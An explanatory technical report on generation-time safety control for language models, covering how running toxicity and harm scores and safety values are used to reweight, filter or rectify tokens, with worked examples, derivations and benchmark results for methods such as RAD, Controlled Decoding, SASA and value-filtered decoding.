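# Scoring text as it is generated to keep toxicity and harm below a limit

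## What it means to score a sentence before it is finished

Generation-time safety control is a family of methods for keeping toxic, hateful or otherwise harmful text out of a language model's output while the model writes it. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a given text will continue; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. The methods add a second model that scores the unfinished response repeatedly as it grows. When the score crosses a chosen limit, called the threshold, the system intervenes, for example by changing the next word, deleting the last few sentences or ending the response.

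Checking only the complete response is simpler, and most services have worked that way. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Judgment to Interference* that the service must then either make the user wait until the check is over, or show the text at once and risk withdrawing it only after the user has read it.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything written so far. A procedure called decoding then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and appends it to the prefix. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The model that writes the text is called the base model. A second model scores its output, and the base model's weights stay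 unchanged throughout.

The beginning of a sentence doesn't determine its end in this procedure. Each draw changes the prefix for the next, so one unlucky token can lead to a response that the prompt gave no reason to expect, and the same prompt can end well on one run and badly on another. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found innocuous sentence openings that led every model they tried to produce highly toxic text. Many of these openings contained an opening quotation mark or broke off in a phrase such as "full of". Human writing has a similar pattern. When the researchers cut web sentences in half and scored the halves separately, the two scores had a slightly negative correlation (−0.08), because usually only one half was toxic.

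Longer harmful responses are also only partly harmful. Li and colleagues assembled about 12,800 harmful responses, all but 160 of them to harmful prompts, and found that fewer than half of the sentences in them were harmful. The harmful words were spread fairly evenly from start to finish. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, adds that most unsafe responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start. This is compatible with an even spread because it concerns only where the first harmful words appear. Long innocent openings followed by a harmful turn are therefore rare in the collected data, and Ant Group's researchers had to construct them, for instance by putting background information or a disclaimer in front of an unsafe answer.

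### Toxicity, hate and harmfulness

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The definition concerns how something is said, so "You are an idiot" is toxic regardless of the topic.

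Hate speech is narrower in one respect. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) defines it as speech that targets individuals or groups based on protected characteristics, such as religion or ethnicity. By this definition, the insult above is not hate speech, but a calmly worded argument that members of some religion should not be allowed to own houses is, even without rude words.

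Harmfulness concerns consequences. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge question-and-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm, including violence, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and hate speech. A pair counts as harmless only if it poses no risk in any category. *BeaverTails* gives the example of a user who asks how to synthesise methamphetamine and gets an accurate, step-by-step answer, which is helpful but extremely harmful, and can also be polite. The crowdworkers had to judge the question and answer together, since the same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on the question. For example, "Yes, she will never notice" is harmless after a question about a surprise party but harmful after one about secretly reading a partner's messages.

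Safety policies for language models usually treat harmfulness as the widest of these attributes. The Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, for example, places insults and hate speech in a single category of "unethical acts" in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), next to separate categories for violence, illegal acts, self-harm and leaks of personal data. A scorer for toxicity alone covers a small part of that list. Hartmann and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers ask about hate speech or the safety of language models and answer with a toxicity score, without mentioning the difference. Toxicity scores can even miss hurtful language. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) examined the replies of a Chinese chatbot called Robert, which had low average scores for toxicity and insult. A manual review of cases where users had reported distress found offensive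 replies despite the low scores, because humour and slang disguised the offence.

### The models that do the scoring

An attribute classifier takes a text and returns a number for a named attribute. Perspective returns numbers between 0 and 1 for toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, threat, profanity and identity attack, which is the closest of these to hate speech. It is safer to use the scores to rank texts, with 0.7 worse than 0.5, than to estimate how many people would call a text toxic. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that uses Perspective as a judge, interprets a score of 0.7 as a prediction that seven out of ten human moderators would call the text toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that interpretation because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real stream of text. Newer classifiers cover harmfulness as a whole. Qwen3Guard,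 for example, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe.

A reward model learns from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and training fits a score R so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 88 percent of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them. A reward model trained this way therefore has no natural zero and no obvious place for a threshold.

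A cost model is a reward model with the sign reversed, so that higher scores mean more harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one on two kinds of human judgement: which of two responses is more harmful, and whether each response is harmful at all. The second kind sets the zero point of the scale. Training pushes harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, as if each were being compared with an imaginary response exactly on the border between the two. A system can therefore use zero as a limit.

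Training on comparisons still affects the cost model's scores, however. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that when both responses in a pair are harmless, the ranking forces the model to score one of them as worse, and that the model reacts to words such as "dangerous" or "lock picking". It gives two harmless responses that the older cost model scored at 0.80 and 0.70, on the unsafe side, while its own model scored them at 0.05 and 0.35. These examples show the kind of error to expect, but two examples chosen by a competitor do not establish how often it happens. The human judgements are also noisy. In BeaverTails, crowdworkers agreed about 82 percent of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 61 percent of the time on which of two responses was less harmful.

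### Rating the text so far and forecasting the end

All of these scorers can rate a finished text. On an unfinished one, a running score can mean two different things.

A text-so-far score rates the prefix as if it were complete. It answers the question of whether the words already on the page are toxic or harmful. A safety value is a forecast. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define it as the probability that the response will turn out safe if the base model simply carries on:

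V(prefix) = P(finished response harmless | prefix, base model continues).

A value of V near 1 means that almost every continuation ends well, and a value near 0 means that almost none does. At the last token, V is either 1 or 0, depending on the verdict on the finished text.

We can estimate V from its definition by letting the base model finish the response many times and counting how often the ending is safe. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 continuations for each prefix to estimate the probability of an unsafe ending, which is 1 − V. The estimate is still rough, because if the true value is 0.72, a count over 16 continuations has a standard error of about 0.11. Generating 16 full continuations at every token would also be far too slow for ordinary use, so researchers use such counts to train a smaller model that predicts the value directly from the prefix.

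The two scores can disagree about the same prefix, as the Qwen Team found while labelling data for a version of Qwen3Guard that reads text as it appears. To find the token at which a response turned bad, the team had several language models continue the text from each token, and flagged the token if at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. This forecast flagged too many tokens, because language models sometimes drift into harmful content whatever the latest token is. The team therefore added a second judge, a large model instructed to rate only the text so far and not to guess what would follow, and counted a token as unsafe only where both methods agreed. This is a sensible way to decide where harm begins, but it would come too late to steer away from harm, since the second judge flags a token only once the harmful words exist.

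The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes an experiment on how often safe openings lead to unsafe continuations. SingProbe is a small classifier that reads the base model's internal activity at each token. The researchers took 500 prompts, each with the opening of a response that was still safe, recorded the SingProbe score at the end of each opening, and had the base model continue it eight times. Another model judged about 2 percent of the continuations unsafe for the openings with the lowest scores, compared with 43 percent for those with the highest. Most of the openings came from responses that had originally turned unsafe, so these percentages do not represent everyday use. The difference between them still matters, because a score that judged only the text so far, even perfectly, would have passed every opening.

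A safety value depends on the base model. The same prefix may score 0.72 with one model and 0.95 with a safer one. The value also describes what would happen without intervention, so it no longer holds exactly once a system starts changing the tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose the response so far reads "People from that town are", and that the base model has only three possible next tokens.

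| Next token | Probability | Safety value after this token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| loud | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| disgusting | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The value after "disgusting" is low but not zero, because the sentence might continue "is what my grandfather used to say, and he was wrong". After "loud", the text could become a fond joke or a tirade.

The prefix has a value of 0.49 + 0.21 + 0.02 = 0.72. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that the value of an unfinished prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. A score based only on the text so far would not flag the five words, even though the forecast chance of a harmful ending is already 28 percent.

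Of those 28 points, "disgusting" accounts for 18 (0.2 × 0.90), "loud" for 9 and "friendly" for 1. Nearly a third of the risk therefore comes from "loud", an ordinary word that no list of banned words would contain.

The averaging rule also means that the changes in value from the base model's possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero. Here, drawing "friendly" raises the value by 0.26, drawing "loud" lowers it by 0.02, and drawing "disgusting" lowers it by 0.62. Left alone, the base model therefore becomes neither safer nor less safe on average as it writes, so any improvement has to come from changing which tokens it draws.

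### RealToxicityPrompts

The standard test in this field is RealToxicityPrompts, from 2020. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 English sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, became the prompt. Around 22,000 of the prompts scored 0.5 or more and counted as toxic. A language model continues each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens in the original study, and Perspective scores every continuation.

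Two numbers summarise the result. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. A prompt with 24 continuations at 0.1 and one at 0.9 has a maximum of 0.9 and counts towards the toxicity probability.

OpenAI's GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 with non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 with toxic ones. GPT-3, a far larger model, did no better. These numbers describe the worst of 25 continuations, and a typical continuation is less toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a 2.6 percent chance would produce a toxicity probability of 0.48. The worst continuations are still the ones that matter for a service that answers millions of people.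 Banning a list of swearwords and slurs only lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability with non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.43.

The test scores the finished continuation, so it can compare methods that use different running scores, or none. It also has all of Perspective's weaknesses. On 100 texts generated by GPT-2, three of the researchers agreed with Perspective 80 percent of the time. Perspective has also changed over time. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the prompts with a later version, the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 percent. Results from different years are comparable only if all the texts were scored with the same version.

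### What a system can do about a bad score

If the running score for "People from that town are" is worse than the operator will accept, the system can reweight every token by its score, making "friendly" more likely and "disgusting" less likely. It can forbid tokens that cross a limit, which removes "disgusting" but keeps the relative odds of "friendly" and "loud". It can cap the harm of the whole response, so that harm in one passage reduces the amount allowed in the next. It can backtrack, deleting some of the text already written and generating it again. Or a streaming monitor, a classifier outside the system that reads the output as it appears, can stop the response.

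## The case for adjusting every token by its score

A system can act on a running score without deciding which scores are unacceptable. It multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by a factor that grows with the token's score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the score is the safety value V, the rule is

new probability of a token ∝ π(token) × e^(λV),

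where ∝ means "is proportional to", π is the base model's probability, V is the safety value after that token, and λ sets the strength of the steering. At λ = 0 nothing changes. In the example "People from that town are", λ = 2 raises "friendly" from 0.5 to about 0.71, and lowers "loud" from 0.3 to 0.24 and "disgusting" from 0.2 to 0.05. If the base model then writes the rest alone, the chance of a harmless ending rises from 72 to 87 percent.

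The rule's main advantage is that it needs no cut-off. This suits reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores have no natural zero, because a constant added to every score cancels in the rescaling. The rule also tolerates small errors. If one token's score is wrong by 0.05, its odds against the other tokens change by about 10 percent at λ = 2, whereas under a threshold rule the same error can decide whether a token near the threshold is available. Finally, no other way of changing the next-token probabilities gives the same safety while staying closer to the base model, as a short proof below shows.

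### Early methods

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), which Dathathri and colleagues published in 2020, changed the base model's internal activity. A small classifier scored that activity for an attribute such as toxicity, and the system computed which changes would improve the score. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) estimate that this takes four times as much computation as ordinary generation, because each token requires two forward passes through the base model and a backward pass equivalent to two more forward passes.

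GeDi and DExperts, both from 2021, change only the output probabilities. GeDi, by Krause and colleagues, uses a small language model that can predict text with or without an attribute, and favours tokens that are more likely in the wanted kind of text. DExperts, by Liu and colleagues, uses an "expert" model trained on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. A token gains probability if the expert rates it as more likely than the anti-expert does. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) also uses a small toxic model as an anti-expert, to suppress toxic tokens while the base model rewrites toxic training data.

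FUDGE, by Yang and Klein, is the earlier method most similar to the rule above. Its classifier takes the prefix plus a candidate token and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the wanted attribute. FUDGE multiplies the base model's probability for the token by this estimate. Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives, by Bayes' rule, the probability of the token given that the finished text has the attribute. In the running example, the products are 0.49, 0.21 and 0.02, which sum to 0.72, so the probabilities are 0.68 for "friendly", 0.29 for "loud" and 0.03 for "disgusting".

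### Reward-Augmented Decoding

Deng and Raffel's method, Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD), became the usual baseline for later work. For its reward model, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity between 0 and 1.

The ratings apply to whole comments, but the reward model has to score unfinished ones. Deng and Raffel therefore compared its prediction after every token with the rating of the whole comment, and gave later tokens more weight:

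loss = Σ t (r_t − r̂)² / (1 + 2 + … + l),

where r_t is the prediction after token t, r̂ is the rating and l is the length of the comment. In a comment of 20 tokens, the last prediction counts for 9.5 percent of the loss and the first for 0.5 percent. A squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome, so r_t approximates the average rating of comments that begin the same way. This is a forecast, like the safety value, but it forecasts how human commenters would continue rather than how the base model would.

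At each step, RAD takes the k most likely tokens, attaches each one to the prefix and computes a reward ρ between 0 and 1, where higher means less toxic. It adds βρ to the token's logit z, which is the raw score that the base model computes before a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

new probabilities = softmax(z + βρ).

Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and rescales the results. Adding βρ to a token's logit therefore multiplies its probability by e^(βρ) before rescaling. This is the rule from the start of this section, with β in place of λ and ρ in place of V.

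Reprocessing the whole text to score k candidates at every step would be slow, so RAD stores the reward model's internal results for earlier tokens and reuses them. This works because the reward model, GPT-2 Small, processes text in one direction only, so a new token doesn't change the results for earlier ones. With 20 candidates at each of 20 steps, the reward model processes 400 tokens instead of 4,200, not counting the prompt.

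Deng and Raffel tested RAD on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives their results for k = 20. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a larger language model, so lower values indicate more fluent text.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.3 |
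| PPLM | 0.376 | 0.240 | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 0.055 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 0.021 | 32.4 |
| RAD, β = 10 | 0.265 | 0.076 | 12.5 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.7 |
| RAD, β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 20.0 |

At β = 100, RAD produced less toxic text than any of the older methods at less than half their perplexity. It also compared well with Quark, which fine-tunes the base model and reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.196 at a perplexity of 12.5, although that toxicity figure comes from an earlier version of Perspective.

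The amount of extra computation depends on the relative size of the two models. Deng and Raffel calculate that RAD with 20 candidates multiplies the arithmetic operations needed for generation by 3.4 with GPT-2 Large, but by only 1.03 with LLaMA 65B, a Meta model that takes about 90 times as many operations to run.

RAD reduced toxicity much less on LLaMA 65B than on GPT-2 Large. At β = 100, LLaMA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.337 to 0.232. The reward model is based on GPT-2 Small, which shares its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) with GPT-2 Large but not with LLaMA. Deng and Raffel suspect that the reward model therefore receives LLaMA's text split in unfamiliar ways, which distorts its scores. They recommend basing the reward model on a small model from the base model's own family.

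### Scoring every candidate at once

RAD still has to run its reward model on each of the k candidates. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, replaced this with a single run. Their reward model reads the prefix once and summarises it in a vector h. The score of a candidate token v is

score(v) = h·w + h·We(v),

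where e(v) is a vector that represents the token, and w and W are learned weights. The term h·w rates the prefix and is the same for every candidate, while h·We(v) is the change that the token would bring. One matrix multiplication gives the scores for the whole vocabulary.

The model that needs less compute is also less flexible. Its scores form a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token. The rank of this table, which is the number of independent patterns in it, cannot exceed the length of h. Some rules require a higher rank, such as a list that allows or blocks particular pairs of first and last names. Scoring toxicity apparently does not, since the rank of the table that RAD had learned was usually below the length of h, and far below the size of the vocabulary. When Troshin and colleagues trained their model to imitate RAD's scores, it matched RAD's trade-off between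 toxicity and fluency. For LLaMA 2 they used a reward model with the same tokenizer, which avoids the mismatch that Deng and Raffel suspected.

A related design, the autoregressive reward model, also scores all tokens in one run by using a small language model's log-probabilities as rewards. *UniARM* (2026) describes how the GenARM method combines several of these models according to stated preferences. An operator could, for instance, give harmlessness more weight than helpfulness without retraining anything.

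### Why the exponential formula is optimal

RAD's formula works, but its inventors did not derive it from a stated goal. Mudgal and colleagues did so for their own method, Controlled Decoding. They wanted new next-token probabilities p that raise the expected safety value without moving far from the base model's probabilities π. They measured the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

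KL(p‖π) = Σ p(z) log(p(z)/π(z)),

where the sum runs over all tokens z. It is zero if p and π are identical and positive otherwise. The goal is to maximise

J(p) = λ [Σ p(z)V(z) − V(prefix)] − KL(p‖π).

The bracket is the gain in safety from drawing the next token from p instead of π. Writing the two sums as one gives

J(p) = Σ p(z) log[π(z)e^(λV(z)) / p(z)] − λV(prefix).

Now let q(z) = π(z)e^(λV(z)) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities q add up to 1. Substituting q gives

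J(p) = log Z − λV(prefix) − KL(p‖q).

Only the last term depends on p, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when p = q. The exponential formula therefore gives the best next-token probabilities.

In the running example, forbidding "disgusting" leaves "friendly" at 0.625 and "loud" at 0.375, which raises the expected safety value from 0.72 to 0.875 with a KL divergence of 0.22. The exponential formula reaches the same safety value when λ is about 2.14, with a KL divergence of only 0.14.

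The proof covers one token at a time and assumes that the base model writes everything after it. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimum for whole responses, which is slightly different. The probability of each complete response is proportional to its original probability times an exponential of its final reward. If a harmless response has reward 1 and a harmful one 0, the next-token probabilities at λ = 2 are 0.65 for "friendly", 0.29 for "loud" and 0.06 for "disgusting". At the same λ, the token-by-token formula therefore lowers the probability of a borderline word like "loud" more than the optimum for whole responses does.

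### Learning the values

The formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of V. Mudgal and colleagues trained a prefix scorer, a model that predicts V for any prefix, in two ways. In one, which follows FUDGE, the base model writes complete responses, a reward model scores them, and the prefix scorer learns to predict the final score from every prefix. The score of a single response is a noisy training target, since the prefix "People from that town are" would get a 1 from one response and a 0 from another, but the average over many responses approaches 0.72.

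The other way, CD-Q, sets the training target for a prefix by applying the averaging rule for safety values to the scorer's own predictions one token later. Only the final token uses the actual reward as its target. If the scorer already rates the three continuations in the running example correctly, the target for the prefix is immediately 0.72. CD-Q can learn from any collection of scored responses, whoever wrote them, but it needs the base model's probabilities during training.

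Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) skipped this training in *ARGS* and applied an existing reward model during generation. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes the simplest version of the rule, which adds a multiple of the reward to the logit of each of the most likely tokens and picks the token with the highest total. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56 percent over ordinary generation, and GPT-4, acting as judge, rated its responses as better or equal in 64.33 percent of cases. But the reward model was trained on complete responses, and proofs discussed later in this report show that such models can score prefixes wrongly.

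In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters to train the scorer properly. They gave the small model Qwen3-1.7B a set of harmful requests and had an independent reward model rate the responses. The average rating was −6.5 without steering, −3.5 with ARGS and 16.3 with a scorer trained on prefixes. On ordinary requests, ARGS lowered the rating from 1.8 to −9.6, while the prefix-trained scorer raised it to 5.5.

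Even a trained scorer can be too weak for subtle attributes. When Mudgal and colleagues steered for helpfulness and harmlessness together, adjusting every token helped little. Their prefix scorers identified the response that people preferred in only 63 percent of test pairs, compared with 71 percent for the reward model. The optimality proof assumes correct values, so it does not apply to scorers this inaccurate. The evidence for adjusting every token is weaker for harmfulness than for toxicity.

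A blockwise variant did much better on the same task. The base model writes K alternative blocks of, say, 32 tokens, and the system keeps the one with the highest prefix score, then repeats. The scorer therefore compares whole passages rather than single words. In a simpler test that rewarded long responses, choosing among 6 blocks at a time worked about as well as writing 50 complete responses and choosing the best. The user also gets text after every block instead of waiting for the end. But choosing among complete responses still worked better for helpfulness and harmlessness.

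### Reading toxicity from the base model itself

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) did without a separate reward model in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*. Their method, SASA, uses the vector that the base model computes internally for the text so far. They ran about 1.4 million non-toxic and 0.6 million toxic comments through the base model, collected the vectors, and calculated the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The calculation needs only the average vector of each group and a measure of how the vectors spread around it, so there is no neural network to train.

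During generation, SASA computes which side of the boundary the text would fall on after each candidate token, and how far from the boundary it would be. It converts these distances into a score between 0 and 1 for each token and applies the same formula as RAD. After a hostile prompt ending in "I wish you", the base model gave "die" a probability of 0.03, and SASA reduced it to 0.003. Because the boundary comes from finished comments, SASA's score is closer to a score of the text so far than to a forecast.

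Ko and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 2 7B with a set of prompts that had consistently drawn toxic text from earlier models. The expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.87 to 0.426 with SASA and to 0.481 with RAD, at nearly the same perplexity. For almost half of the prompts, at least one of SASA's 25 continuations was still toxic. SASA did better on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, where expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.727 to 0.234. The researchers suggest that such a model's internal vectors carry more information about toxicity. SASA was also faster than RAD. A run that took 2.9 hours with Llama 2 alone took 3.1 hours with SASA and 5.6 with RAD, although neither method reused earlier computation in this comparison.

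*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) later reported less favourable results. It tested the methods on GPT-2 Large at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at 0.1, odds of 5 to 3 between two tokens become about 165 to 1. SASA's adjustments were too small to overcome such odds, and it lowered the expected maximum toxicity only from 0.591 to 0.579, while RAD lowered it to 0.134. At a temperature of 1.0, both methods worked on GPT-2 Large, but on the newer Qwen3-4B, RAD lowered toxicity only from 0.589 to 0.481, and SASA only to 0.558. Good results on GPT-2 therefore do not guarantee good results on current models, though stronger settings might have done more. Saglam and Kalogerias tried strengths only up to β = 100, whereas Ko and colleagues went up to 500.

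### Safe text changes too

The main objection to adjusting every token is that it also alters harmless text. The formula changes the odds between any two tokens whose scores differ, even if both are fine. In the running example, "loud" loses a fifth of its probability, although 70 percent of its continuations are harmless. The effects are larger at the strengths RAD uses. If two harmless tokens have rewards of 0.99 and 0.95, β = 100 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by e^4, or about 55, even though the difference of 0.04 may be only noise in the reward model. Entesari and colleagues describe "oversteering", in which excessive steering degrades the text and may make the system favour responses that exploit flaws in the scorer. Einbinder and colleagues propose filtering tokens instead, and the next section covers their comparison with these methods.

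Defenders can reply that λ can be kept small. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves that, for both ARGS and Controlled Decoding, the KL divergence over a whole response has an upper limit proportional to the steering strength and the number of tokens. Halving λ therefore halves the limit, though a response twice as long doubles it again. But weak steering also reduces harmful tokens less. At λ = 0.5, "disgusting" still has a probability of 0.14. At λ = 10 it falls to 0.00006, but "loud" also falls, from 0.3 to 0.04, so no single λ removes "disgusting" without also suppressing "loud".

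A better reply is to steer fewer tokens. Hu and colleagues apply the exponential formula only where the base model is uncertain about the next token. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. A threshold of around 1.0 worked best across models and tasks, and the running example, with an entropy of 1.03, would just exceed it. Steering between 20 and 80 percent of the tokens gave the best results for nearly all models. Steering more brought no further gain and sometimes made the responses worse. Harmful requests produced more uncertainty, so the method intervened more often on them. This brings back a cut-off, but on the base model's uncertainty rather than on harm. It can also miss cases, since a token that the base model is sure of may still lead to harm.

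Better scorers also help. Troshin and colleagues trained theirs to give unrelated tokens the same score as the prefix, which leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged when none of the candidate tokens is relevant. This made the text more fluent. But e^(λV) is never zero, however good the scorer, so, as they point out, methods of this kind can make toxic text less likely but cannot prevent it.

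## The case for forbidding tokens that cross a limit

A filter removes every token that would take the safety value V below a limit c and keeps the base model's relative odds among the rest. In the running example, "People from that town are", a limit of 0.5 removes "disgusting" and leaves "friendly" at 0.625 and "loud" at 0.375, still at odds of 5 to 3. When no likely token would take V below the limit, the filter leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

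Control engineers have long used filters that intervene only to prevent harm, such as one that stops a car from hitting an obstacle but otherwise leaves the steering to the driver. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies this idea to AI systems and calls a filter "least-restrictive" if it gives the system as much freedom as possible while preventing every safety violation. The argument for forbidding tokens is similar. Most of what a language model writes is harmless, so a safety method should leave most of it unchanged.

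### Dead ends

An early method of this kind, called rectification, caps a token's probability and removes the token only in the worst cases. Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation*, define a dead end as a prefix from which the finished text will turn out toxic with probability at least b. Their condition is:

if P(token leads to a dead end or directly to a toxic ending) ≥ p, then new probability of the token ≤ 1 − bp.

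Adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same longer prefix, so p is 1 if the token leads to a dead end and 0 if it does not. A token that leads to a dead end can have a probability of at most 1 − b, and other tokens have no cap.

To enforce this for every b at once, the researchers train a small model to predict a quantity Q, which is minus the probability of a toxic ending. The cap is then

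new probability of the token ≤ 1 + Q.

Ideally, Q would be based on the safest possible choice of later tokens, so that it counted only unavoidable toxic endings. In practice, the model learns Q from ordinary continuations, which makes the cap stricter than necessary. When Q is learned this way, 1 + Q equals the safety value, so the rule is that no token may be more probable than its safety value.

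In the running example, "friendly" (probability 0.5, value 0.98) and "loud" (probability 0.3, value 0.70) satisfy the rule. "Disgusting" has a probability of 0.2 but a value of only 0.10, so its probability is cut to 0.10. If the other two tokens receive the remaining 0.10 in proportion to their probabilities, the chance of a harmless ending rises from 72 to 80 percent.

The cap would have left "disgusting" alone if its initial probability had been 0.09, even though nine in ten of its continuations end badly. The researchers therefore added a threshold ε and lowered the cap to (1 + Q − ε)/(1 − ε), which removes any token for which 1 + Q is below ε. Setting ε = 0.3 removes "disgusting" and leaves the odds between the other two tokens unchanged, as a filter would.

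They tested rectification on GPT-2 with RealToxicityPrompts and measured these toxicity probabilities:

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 83.2% | 32.3% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.1 | 60.3% | 16.8% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.3 | 36.9% | 9.5% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.4 | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Redrawing whole continuations | 32.2% | 5.3% |
| Redrawing and rectification, ε = 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.6% |

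A much simpler method, redrawing whole continuations, generates up to four complete continuations and keeps the first one with a toxicity score of at most 0.01, or the least toxic if none qualifies. It did better than rectification with ε = 0.3, and slightly better than rectification with ε = 0.4 on non-toxic prompts. Rectification was clearly better only on toxic prompts at the strictest setting, where four attempts are often not enough. The two methods work well together.

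Rectification also transferred between models. A scorer based on GPT-2 Small and trained on text from GPT-2 XL lowered GPT-3's toxicity from 54 to 5 percent on about 1,200 especially difficult prompts. This worked because the models share a vocabulary. On GPT-2 XL, the same setting (ε = 0.3) lowered toxicity from 61 to 10 percent and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.5 to 21.6.

One of the researchers' examples illustrates why the filter should act early. The prompt describes a taxi driver who drives away yelling. With rectification from the start, the continuation scored 3 percent for toxicity. When rectification began after the base model had written "I'm going to kill", it could only steer the sentence to "something", and the score was 44 percent.

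Cao and colleagues also extended the method to several attributes at once. Their scorer predicts a vector that summarises how the text is likely to continue, and each unwanted attribute has its own list of weights. Multiplying the vector by an attribute's weights gives Q for that attribute. An operator who already filters toxicity could add another attribute by fitting a list of weights for it, without training a new scorer.

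### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues dropped the cap and kept only the removal. Their method, value-filtered decoding, looks for the next-token probabilities q that stay closest to the base model's probabilities π without allowing any token below the limit:

minimise KL(q‖π), subject to q(z) = 0 for every token z with V(z) < c.

The solution is

q(z) = π(z)/Z if V(z) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise,

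where Z is the base model's total probability for the permitted tokens. The proof is short. Call this solution π_c. For any q that satisfies the constraint,

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π_c) + log(1/Z).

The last term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = π_c.

In the earlier comparison, the exponential formula reached the same average safety value as the filter with a smaller divergence. This does not contradict the proof, because the exponential formula constrains only the average value of the next token, while the filter constrains every token. The exponential formula still gives "disgusting" a probability of 0.04, so an operator who considers some tokens unacceptable has to accept the filter's larger divergence.

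Einbinder and colleagues also prove that, if the values are exact, the filter never makes the base model less safe on average. The proof works backwards from the end of the response:

- After the last token, the response is either harmless or harmful, and both models get the same verdict.
- One token earlier, the base model's safety value is an average over its possible next tokens. The filter removes only tokens below c. Since the prefix itself has a value of at least c, the removed tokens were pulling the average down, so removing them can only raise it.
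- The same reasoning applies to the token before that, and so on back to the prompt.

With exact values, the filter would do much better than this. V is 0 after the last token of a harmful response, so any limit above zero forbids that token. If at least one first token is permitted, the filter can always find a permitted next token, because by the averaging rule at least one must be as safe as the prefix. Every response would therefore end harmless under any such limit, and the limit would only determine how early the filter acts. In practice the values are estimates, so harmful responses can still get through.

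### Redrawing instead of scoring the whole vocabulary

Computing V for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands would be far too slow, so value-filtered decoding draws one token from the base model and estimates V for the prefix with that token added. If the estimate is at least c, the system keeps the token. Otherwise it draws up to K − 1 more candidates and keeps the first one that passes the same test. Tokens that pass follow the distribution π_c exactly.

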